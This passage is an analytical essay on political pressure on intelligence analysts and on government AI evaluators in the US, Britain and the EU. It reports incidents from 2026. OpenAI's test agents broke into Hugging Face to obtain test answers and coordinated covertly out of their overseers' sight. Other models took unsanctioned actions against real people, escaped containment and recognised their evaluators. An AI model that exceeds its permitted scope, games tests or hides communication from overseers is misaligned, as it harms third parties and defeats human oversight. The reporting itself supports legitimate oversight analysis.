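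The organisers had not chosen a panel to argue that the CIA was too alarmed, so the exercise could only make the estimate more alarming, even though it looked like the competition between rival analysts that reformers often recommend. A fair test of the agency's judgment would have needed critics on both sides, or critics whose views nobody knew beforehand.

Rovner counts the affair as politicisation by the Ford administration, and his theory helps explain its timing. President Gerald Ford was committed to arms control with Moscow, and Ronald Reagan was challenging him from the right for the Republican nomination. Rovner treats a popular challenger within the party as a sign that a leader's own supporters have become a critical constituency. But the estimate moved toward the views of Ford's critics and away from the policy he had been defending. The case therefore fits the part of the theory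 about domestic opposition better than the part about leaders seeking support for their commitments.

Analysts can't avoid this sort of pressure by always leaning toward caution or always leaning toward alarm. Raising the count of communist fighters in 1967 would have embarrassed a president at war, while a low estimate of Soviet strength in 1976 angered people who wanted more weapons. The president and these critics all wanted a firm policy against communism, so an analyst could not have told from their ideology alone which error was safer.

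### Why leaders may not want an early warning

Leaders may dislike warnings even on subjects where they have made no promises, because preparing for a disaster seems to win fewer votes than helping afterwards. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared disaster spending with votes in American counties over the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They adjusted for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election.

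When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on the vote. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle, and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

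They also found no clear sign that the damage itself reduced the vote for the president's party, though it may have done so when a disaster struck close to an election. A president who ignores a flood warning may therefore lose few votes when the flood comes, and can gain some by sending money to the victims. One who acts on the warning pays for the defences now and gets no credit for them. Under the threshold rule, a leader with these incentives should wait for a higher probability of disaster than the public would want, which gives an assessor who wants to please the leader a reason to wait too.

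The study measured spending and votes, not warnings, and its findings may not extend to war, since no relief payment can make up for a defeat. Voters may also have good reason to withhold credit if they can't tell useful flood defences from wasteful ones. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of more recent research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, casts doubt on voters' indifference and reports that legislators underestimate public support for preparation. But leaders who believe that voters don't care about preparation have the same reason to dislike an early warning whether or not they are right.

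### Questions and pressure

Leaders should question their assessors, and an assessor who resents every question is a poor judge of which ones are improper. In the 1980s Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, edited analysts' drafts closely and sent many back. His supporters said he was correcting sloppy work. Some analysts thought he forwarded only drafts that took a hard line on foreign threats. Rovner uses the case to show how hard it is for outsiders to tell sincere criticism from a pretext. A historian could test the two accounts by checking whether Gates returned weak hard-line drafts as often as equally weak but more reassuring ones, as he should have if he cared only about quality.

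The Vietnam dispute contains a clear example of each kind of conduct. In April 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who had come to doubt the military's claims of progress, asked the CIA for its own regular estimates of enemy strength, without telling it what the total should be. The command in Saigon decided on the total before it discussed the evidence. Abrams did argue about which groups belonged in the count, but his cable also relied on how the press would react, which had no bearing on how many fighters there were.

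Investigators can also check whether the final assessment includes dissent. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons recorded the agencies' disagreements, while the 1967 estimate hid the CIA's. They can compare drafts to see what changed and whether new evidence arrived in between. During the war against the Islamic State, civilian analysts complained that military officials were reworking their conclusions to make the campaign look more successful. Rovner noted in *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?* that critics called this a clear case of politicisation before much detail was public.

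Pressure is also a more likely explanation than persuasion if an estimate moves toward a leader's position soon after a public commitment, with no new evidence. But analysts may adjust their work without any prompting. Rovner (2015), in *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal*, warned of "soft politicization", in which intelligence officials tone down unwelcome assessments to keep their access to leaders. A search for threatening messages would not detect this.

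### The removals of 2025

In March 2025 President Donald Trump invoked an eighteenth-century wartime law to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, which he said was acting at the direction of Venezuela's government. In April the National Intelligence Council judged that the government was probably not directing the gang. In May, after that assessment became public, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, removed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Critics in Congress thought she was punishing the two officials for contradicting the president.

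Before the council finished its April assessment, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, Joe Kent, emailed its officials asking them to rewrite parts of it so that nobody could use it against her or the president. A request for more evidence would have been proper, but Kent, like Abrams in 1967, also objected to the political effect of a finding. The administration's defenders said he was only asking for better analysis. The council kept its main conclusion.

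In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two months earlier, the agency had judged in a leaked preliminary assessment that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Trump had said that the strikes obliterated their targets. The Pentagon gave no detailed explanation for the removal, and an official said only that Hegseth had lost confidence in Kruse. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, accused the administration of treating intelligence as a loyalty test. The evidence that Hegseth removed Kruse because of the assessment is weaker than in Collins's case, since it rests mainly on timing and Hegseth removed two naval commanders on the same day.

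The two assessments had contradicted the president in opposite directions. The council described a smaller threat from Venezuela's government than he had claimed, and the Defense Intelligence Agency described a larger remaining threat from Iran. If both men lost their posts for what their organisations had written, they would have had to agree with the president each time to keep them, because neither a general rule of caution nor one of alarm would have protected both.

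The remaining analysts also learn what their leaders think much more precisely from dismissals than from a casual remark. In the missile example, if the hint had a typical error of 2 instead of 10, the analyst's report would fall from 67 to 60, the manager's own figure, even though the analyst's evidence still pointed to 100.

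## Who appoints, funds and can silence government AI evaluators

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, such as helping a user break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The United States has a small centre for this in its Commerce Department, and Britain has the AI Security Institute, or AISI. The European Union's evaluator is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and takes advice from a panel of independent scientists. Like intelligence agencies, these bodies get their leaders and money from politicians who may dislike their findings. Unlike intelligence agencies, which don't need consent from the countries they watch, the American and British evaluators also need consent from the companies whose models they test.

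### Three evaluators compared

The American centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement laboratory. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out the centre's duties and that neither federal officials nor AI companies have to listen to it. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but the EU's AI Act gives the AI Office several.

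| | US centre (CAISSI) | Britain's AISI | EU AI Office and scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints and removes the head** | The Commerce Department, though the White House forced out one director | The science department, which contains the institute | The European Commission, which also selects the panel's experts |
| **Yearly budget** | $10 million, plus $5 million in 2026 from a loan | About $80–90 million | A share of the Commission's budget |
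| **Legal basis** | No statute defines its role | No statute defines its role | The AI Act |
| **Access to models** | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Power to demand documents and access, with fines for refusal |
| **Right to publish** | None in statute, and officials have ordered a halt | None in statute, but it does publish | The Commission decides, within confidentiality rules |
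| **Who would punish a miss (inferred)** | The president, Congress and the press | Ministers, Parliament and the press | The European Parliament and member states |
| **Who would punish a false alarm (inferred)** | The White House, and developers by withholding access | Ministers, and developers by withholding access | Developers in court, and governments that want lighter rules |

The last two rows are inferences from each body's position, not a record of actual punishments.

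Comparisons of the American and British budgets differ because they count the American money differently. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, from November 2026, gives the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. Transformer counts $15 million for 2026 because it includes a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. It puts AISI's funding at almost six times that amount. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

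AISI also has more than three times the centre's staff and closer ties to the head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. No statute protects AISI's reports, so British ministers could probably halt them much as American officials halted the centre's. They have not done so, either because they have had less reason to or because they have chosen not to.

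### A new purpose and a four-day director

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first name change in 2025, which came with a change of purpose. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes his department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy, reported that the centre would now be industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research.

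The duties listed on the centre's NIST page now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That duty gives the centre a reason to keep quiet about dangers in American models, because a foreign regulator could quote its findings. This is an inference from the stated duty and doesn't show that the centre ever softened a report.

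In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, became the centre's director. The White House forced him out four days later. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which cites the Washington Post, officials acted after they realised where he had worked. The administration was feuding with Anthropic at the time. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

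Burns had hardly had time to assess anything, and the White House objected to his former employer, not to a finding. His case therefore differs from that of Mike Collins, whose council had contradicted the president on Venezuela. The objection to Burns gives the next director no direct reason to lean toward alarm or silence. It could still affect how they judge particular companies, because many people qualified to test advanced models have worked for a developer. A director who once worked for a company out of favour with the White House might be harder on it to prove their loyalty, while one from a favoured company would have no such incentive.

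In May the centre's announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI disappeared from the department's website. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed sources who said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI.

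### The instruction to stop publishing

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June asked AI companies to submit advanced models voluntarily for government testing up to 30 days before release to other partners. Budd (2026), a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd to two White House officials, describes how the order divided the work. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency would develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

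A week later the Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The centre could still test models and advise other agencies. The Journal again relied on unnamed sources, though Transformer and members of Congress later treated the halt as fact. The White House praised Cairncross and told the Journal that the whole administration was working closely together.

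The halt was partial. The centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. On 23 July it released a joint study with AISI, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which it updated on 12 August. Both assessments are of Chinese models. The text of the joint study names the Chinese models it compares but refers to their strongest American rivals only as a group.

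The centre was already publishing little about individual American models. In a June 2026 copy of NIST's news list, the summaries mention evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek since the centre's 2025 renaming. Its joint pre-release tests with Britain date from before the renaming. The June instruction may therefore have deprived the public of fewer reports on American models than the word "halt" suggests, though it did remove the possibility that the centre would publish an alarming one.

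The centre also stopped reporting some findings on Chinese models. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained that it no longer reported whether these models repeated government propaganda or censored their answers (Khanna, 2026). In its AI plan, the administration had told the centre to study this and to publish evaluations where appropriate. By November, according to AP, the centre had stopped publishing its research.

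### From Fall's resignation to the White House

Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over from Burns in April and resigned in July for disputed reasons. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. Khanna's letter says public reporting indicated that the White House had ousted Fall, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the administration gave no reason. The evidence that the White House forced him out is therefore much weaker than in Burns's case.

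Arvind Raman became acting director while holding a demanding job as head of NIST, for which he had won confirmation earlier that month (NIST, 2026). In July the department said it could name a permanent director within weeks, but AP found in November that the department had still not done so. An acting head who also runs another agency has less time to defend an unwelcome finding, and superiors can replace him without the publicity of a dismissal. But Raman would still have his main job if he lost this one, which could make him bolder. No public evidence shows which effect is stronger.

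The centre was also losing influence over decisions. According to Straight Arrow, the Commerce Department cited national security in June when it barred Anthropic from offering its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreigners. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the technology days earlier and that officials briefed Fall, but that the tests seem to have had little effect on the decision. It attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and left the centre off the list of participants.

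In June, Budd asked for the centre to publish as much as possible, although AP dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that five Democratic senators asked on 3 August for an unclassified explanation of how the administration decided to restrict access to advanced models. By then the White House had prepared a voluntary testing framework but had not said what was in it. On 13 August, Khanna wrote to Lutnick asking him to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the testing agreements from the website and the blocking of assessments, and to reply by 1 September.

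The writers of these letters pressed the administration to publish, but not all of them did so out of fear of AI. Budd praised the centre for exposing flaws in DeepSeek's models and thought open research helped American companies. The five senators worried that secretive restrictions would drive customers to Chinese products. Khanna wanted more findings about Chinese propaganda. A centre that tried to please all of them would publish a great deal about the weaknesses of Chinese models, but the writers gave it much less encouragement to publish bad news about American ones.

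On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The centre's newest name probably comes from this order. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* also lists as members the Pentagon's technology chief and the heads of the consumer protection and federal personnel agencies.

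On 8 November AP reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. Eleven days later 26 members of the House of Representatives, including seven Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that the caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief lawmakers after AI security incidents. The briefings could give lawmakers a source of advice outside the White House, but the caucus cannot order the centre to publish.

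### Suppression, secrecy or influence

Critics quoted by AP fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. The timing partly supports them, since officials stopped the reports just as models became much better at hacking. But no leaked draft or former employee's account shows that anyone changed the centre's conclusions. In the case of Venezuela, by contrast, leaked emails showed Joe Kent trying to change the assessment. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, also lobbied for it to have more money and responsibility, so the industry was not united in asking for silence. The company may have preferred a familiar civilian tester to security officials who might delay its products.

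The documents offer more evidence of a takeover by security officials. The executive order gave classified testing to the NSA and its partners, and a national security memorandum from the same week discussed AI threats without mentioning the centre. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order created a new group to do the centre's existing work. They also saw the halt to the centre's reports as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control. Clayton's appointment in October fits the same trend.

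Security officials can have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed report on how well a model attacks a network could help an attacker choose tools, and a developer may need time to repair a weakness. Neither reason applies to a report that a Chinese model censors its answers, and neither explains the removal of Burns.

Officials who wanted to protect the industry would release reassuring results on American models and hold back alarming ones, while officials who wanted secrecy would hold back both. Outsiders can't tell which motive explains the centre's silence, but an inspector with access to its files could test the two explanations by comparing the centre's findings with what it released.

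AP also reports a more hopeful view, that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Davis reported a similar argument about intelligence, that it is worse for leaders to ignore analysts than to be too close to them. AISI has close links to the prime minister and still finds faults in the models it tests. The American centre kept its distance from the White House in the spring and had little say over Fable and Mythos.

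Yet so far the centre has only an informal duty to report, with no new budget or legal role, and Congress controls its regular funding. Closeness to a leader does less harm when the leader wants to hear about dangers, but in September Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The centre's staff know their boss's opinion well, which is the condition that produces yes-men in Prendergast's model. Only their boss can reward them for being right if nobody outside reads their reports.

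Of the three accounts, the one describing a takeover by security officials explains the most events on the public record. The hope of influence is a prediction that may still come true, and the charge of suppression needs evidence from inside the centre.

### Reasons for an evaluator to raise the alarm

An evaluator also has reasons to exaggerate. Governments founded these bodies to look for dangers, so if one found none for several years, people would ask why taxpayers should keep funding it. Benjamin Friedman argues that agencies exaggerate threats when their budgets depend on those threats, and his argument applies here even if every employee is honest.

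Frightening news seems to increase political interest in the American centre. Transformer attributes part of the recent interest in strengthening it to awareness of cybersecurity risks and the chaotic response to Mythos. One bill before the House would write the centre's role into law and authorise $20 million for it. A draft of another bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, ten times the centre's regular budget. Neither proposal is evidence that the centre has overstated a danger to get money.

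The events of June 2026 also show a limit to this incentive. As models became better at cyberattacks, the White House gave the NSA and other security agencies a leading role in testing them. When a small office raises an alarm, any new money for the subject can go elsewhere, because larger agencies take an interest too. A director who foresaw this would have less to gain from exaggerating than Friedman's argument implies.

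The technology industry weakens the incentive further. Friedman contrasted warnings about national security, which hardly anyone disputes, with warnings about pollution, which businesses do dispute. AI evaluation is closer to pollution, because a developer that would lose sales has the money and expertise to dispute a warning about its own model.

That developer has no such reason to dispute a warning about a Chinese rival. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued in July that the push to restrict Chinese models mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic. If an American evaluator overstates the danger of an American model, the developer and the White House may both object, but few people in Washington will complain if it does the same for a Chinese model, and some American companies may profit. Evaluators therefore have reason to exaggerate the danger of foreign models and understate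 that of domestic ones. The centre's choice of what to publish is consistent with these incentives, but only a check of the findings themselves could show whether they were exaggerated.

Fear of missing a catastrophe should push evaluators toward alarm about every model. Few public bodies do this work, so after a disaster an inquiry would quickly identify the one that had tested the model. In this respect an evaluator is more like a volcano observatory than like one analyst among thousands. In September, ten members of the House described recent incidents with AI models as "warning shots" in a letter quoted by FedScoop and said Congress might not get another, and an evaluator who had called one of those models safe would have faced criticism.

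The centre's lack of authority gives it some protection from blame. Its director could tell an inquiry that nobody had to follow the centre's advice and that the company had granted only limited access. A written warning on file, even a classified one, would strengthen that defence, as it did for officials in Washington after Pearl Harbor.

Secrecy therefore changes how much blame an evaluator risks for each kind of error. The developer, the press and rival experts can all attack a published warning that proves false, but only a few officials know about one in a classified file. A cautious evaluator who can't publish has reason to warn often in private, as protection against a future inquiry, and to say nothing in public. The evaluator would then seem unworried to outsiders, while the officials reading its memos might be growing tired of them. No public evidence shows whether this is happening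 at the centre.

### The price of voluntary access

When an evaluator needs a developer's agreement to test a model, the developer decides what the evaluator can test, when testing starts, how long it lasts and which version the testers receive. In the joint study of Kimi K3, the testers used American models with their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. With only the public versions, they might have missed a danger that appeared once someone got around the safeguards.

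Even a Chinese model that anyone may use can be hard to test fully. Moonshot AI hosted its Kimi K3 model in a way that limited testers to a few cyber evaluations, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from one set of 41 tasks. Downloadable models, such as GLM-5.2, are easier to test. An evaluator can run them on its own computers without permission, and the developer can't stop the testing if it dislikes the results.

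A developer that can refuse the next test has a way to punish a warning, and it may resent a correct warning as much as a false one. This changes the threshold rule. Let L be the harm to the evaluator from losing access, and suppose it loses access whenever it warns. A warning then costs L if the danger is real and C_F + L if it is not, while silence still costs C_M if the danger is real. Warning is the cheaper choice only when

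p > (C_F + L) / (C_F + C_M).

If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 19, the threshold for warning is a 5% chance of danger when the evaluator risks no loss of access. The threshold rises to 10% when the loss from losing access, L, is 1, and to 30% when L is 5. When L is 19, it reaches 100%, so the evaluator would not warn even if it were nearly certain of the danger. If the developer punished only false alarms, the same loss of 19 would raise the threshold to about 51%. Anyone who can punish true warnings heavily enough can therefore silence an assessor completely, even if its tests improve.

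L includes possible harm to the public as well as to the evaluator, because an evaluator that loses access to the next model may miss a worse danger in it. An honest evaluator could therefore decide to describe a moderate problem quietly to keep testing. An evaluator afraid for its budget would do the same and give the same explanation, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

Developers tolerate some criticism from evaluators without cutting them off. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published description of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's description of Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, though neither lists any from the American centre. But a company can fix such problems before release and present the repairs as evidence of care. A finding that the model was too dangerous to sell would cost the company far more, and the published descriptions give little indication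 of how a developer would react to one.

Developers can also turn to private evaluators. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but AP notes that the companies can limit those firms' access or do without them. In September, six technology companies promised audits and outside evaluations in a voluntary accord with the White House. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked AP what role remains for government testing if companies can hire their own evaluators. If developers can choose between a strict public tester and a lenient private one, the public tester risks becoming irrelevant unless it is lenient too. This incentive is plausible, but its effect has not been documented so far.

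### The European Union's qualified alert

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office powers that don't depend on a developer's consent. The office can request documents from the developer of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks). It can also demand access to the model itself, including its source code, if the documents don't show whether the developer has obeyed the law or if the office is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the threshold rule, these powers should reduce L, because a developer can't legally punish a warning by refusing the next test.

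Article 90 of the Act adds a formal way for outside scientists to raise the alarm. The Commission selects experts for a scientific panel, and they must be independent of AI developers. The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. Developers of these especially capable models have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the dangers.

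The alert must describe the facts, explain why the panel is worried and name a contact at the developer. The panel may also include information it gathered on its own initiative. The AI Office then informs a board of representatives from the member states, and may request documents or examine the model. If the examination raises serious and well-founded concerns, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

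The Act requires only suspicion, not proof, for an alert. This low threshold makes sense because an alert starts an investigation rather than a ban, so a false alarm does the public much less harm than a mistaken ban would. Wirtz recommended inexpensive responses to uncertain military warnings for the same reason. But the Act also requires a concrete, identifiable risk, which experts with only a general worry about where AI was heading could not easily show.

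The experts' personal incentives are harder to predict. Most have careers outside the panel, so the Commission cannot threaten their livelihoods the way a government can threaten an official's. But it chooses them, and those who want another term may avoid embarrassing it. An expert who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to stay quiet, whatever the rules on current conflicts of interest. The panel acts as a group, so its members may also wait for a respected colleague to speak first, as the analysts in Scharfstein and Stein's model would.

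The panel can choose whether to send an alert, and the AI Office can choose whether to act on it. If the office does nothing and a disaster follows, the panel can point to its warning and the office will have to answer for ignoring it. This gives the panel a reason to send alerts and the office a reason to investigate them. But the office both assesses models and enforces the law, and a developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Officials who expect a long case may want much stronger evidence than the panel needed for its alert.

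Article 90 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to publish the scientific panel's alerts. If the Commission keeps them confidential, outsiders who see no action can't tell whether the panel sent no alert or the AI Office did not act on one. The panel's power to send alerts has applied only since 2 August 2026, too short a time to establish how readily the experts will use it.

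## How government warnings about AI have been received

Since late 2025, AISI and other official bodies have made enough judgments about AI that outsiders can compare some of them with later events. These comparisons are harder to make than those for tornado warnings, and some of the evidence comes from companies or from politicians who overrode their own testers.

### The evidence dilemma

World leaders commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* series after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international bodies. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI models gain abilities quickly but evidence about the risks takes time to collect. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm,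 while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

Davis saw a similar conflict in intelligence work, where evidence often becomes solid only when an attack is imminent. An intelligence agency that waits usually learns more about the same enemy, but AI developers may replace a model before anyone has finished studying it.

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 19. Restricting the model at once has an expected harm of 0.9, because there is a 90% chance that the restriction is needless. Suppose they could instead wait six months for a conclusive study, and that a tenth of the harm from a dangerous model would occur in that time. Waiting would then have an expected harm of only 0.19. But if developers have replaced the model by the time the study appears,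 and the findings don't apply to the new one, officials face the same choice as before. Restricting the new model would add 0.9, bringing the total expected harm to 1.09.

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they don't say how to weigh the two errors against each other. They warn that tests run before a model's release don't reliably predict its effects. Tests often overstate a model's practical usefulness because they leave out the complications of real work. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test can fail to reveal a dangerous ability. An evaluator who relies on tests can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk even without an incentive to do so.

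### Britain's tests of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the company considered it so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. AISI ran its own tests on the model and published the results the same month.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In these short exercises, the model had to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take humans 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average,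 compared with 16 for the next best model.

AISI interpreted this result cautiously. It had told the model to attack and given it access to the network, which had no active defenders or defensive software. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but AISI did not treat the failure as proof that it was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary computer systems.

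Journalists drew different conclusions from these results. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* presented them as a warning about the speed of AI development. Tom Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, thought it was still unclear whether the model posed the fundamental threat that Anthropic claimed. Each article reflected part of what AISI had written. An evaluator that states its limits clearly can still get a reputation for raising alarms, because journalists choose which of its statements to put in headlines.

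Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, had objected to Anthropic's announcement before he saw AISI's results. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he argued that the company had given the model an easier job than a real attacker would face, that openly downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

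Marcus's response to AISI was more mixed. In *Claude Mythos, evaluated*, he found the model much less frightening than a newspaper columnist had suggested, but accepted that it was more useful to attackers than earlier models were. His later charge of misplaced panic was aimed at social media users rather than AISI. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* criticised their reaction to a graph from METR, a research non-profit that estimates how long a task AI models can complete.

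In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded on the company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, that rise could easily be chance. The new version was also the first model to finish the industrial simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. That result is harder to dismiss because it shows that the model could succeed at least sometimes.

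AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take an expert. In November 2025 it calculated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied yearly increase from almost threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

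Its uncertainty was justified. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure the limits of the model's ability. AISI also capped how much computing power each model could use, which kept the results comparable but understated what the models could do.

AISI's early estimates turned out too low, the opposite of what one would expect from an agency exaggerating a danger to get money. But AISI said its trend line was not a prediction or a fixed law, so the revisions are only weak evidence about its motives.

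The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that current cyber capabilities follow a long-standing trend and are not an unexpected jump. AISI's view is that the two newest models had substantially exceeded its trends. This disagreement matters more for forecasting the next model than for protecting networks from current ones, and the Forum agrees that today's models pose credible risks.

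Some sceptics quoted by Epoch AI argue that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. AISI's results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 finished the company-network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. This weakens any claim that Anthropic's model was unique, but it doesn't reduce the danger, because attackers could then misuse either model.

AISI's practical advice didn't depend on settling these disputes. AISI told organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs. These precautions are cheap and also protect against human attackers, so they are worthwhile even if an attack by AI is unlikely. Many intelligence warnings don't include instructions like these.

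### What the summer's break-ins add

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reports that they did this to get the answers to a cyber test. The agents had been leaving each other messages since May without OpenAI's knowledge. On 4 July, changes they made to an internal system caused an outage. OpenAI withdrew the access they had gained but kept training them, and within days they had found another way to communicate. Records of their reasoning suggest that some recognised they were exceeding the scope of the test.

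Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls the attack a warning shot. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. One of them, Ajeya Cotra of METR, told Axios that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers.

The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covers break-ins by both companies' models, and the centre's next newsletter reports that Meta later found similar behaviour in its own models.

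These incidents weaken the argument that models could attack only the artificial networks in AISI's tests. They don't resolve the question AISI left open, because breaking into a real company doesn't show that its systems were well defended. OpenAI's agents were also a different system from Mythos Preview, and many of them worked together.

The break-ins also revealed a danger that AISI's April evaluation had not measured, because the agents attacked companies without being told to and AISI had tested only how well a model could attack on instruction. AISI had examined related problems separately. In March it introduced a test of whether agents could break out of the closed environments developers use to contain them. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its own such environments had identified AISI by name and worked out who one of the human operators was.

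AISI then had its own incident during a routine cyber test, when agents took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. TechLetters, a security newsletter, reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had given the agents internet access, so they didn't escape from a closed environment.

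AISI disclosed the incident even though it was embarrassing for an institute whose job is to test such models safely. The disclosure is some evidence of candour, but outsiders can't tell from one case whether AISI has kept other problems quiet.

AISI's blog shows how its concerns had changed by the autumn. On 28 September it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's earlier models did. On 1 October it described new security for its own tests, and later that month it examined why Mythos 5 had misbehaved. Another October post set out the technical practices AISI thought AI developers most urgently needed.

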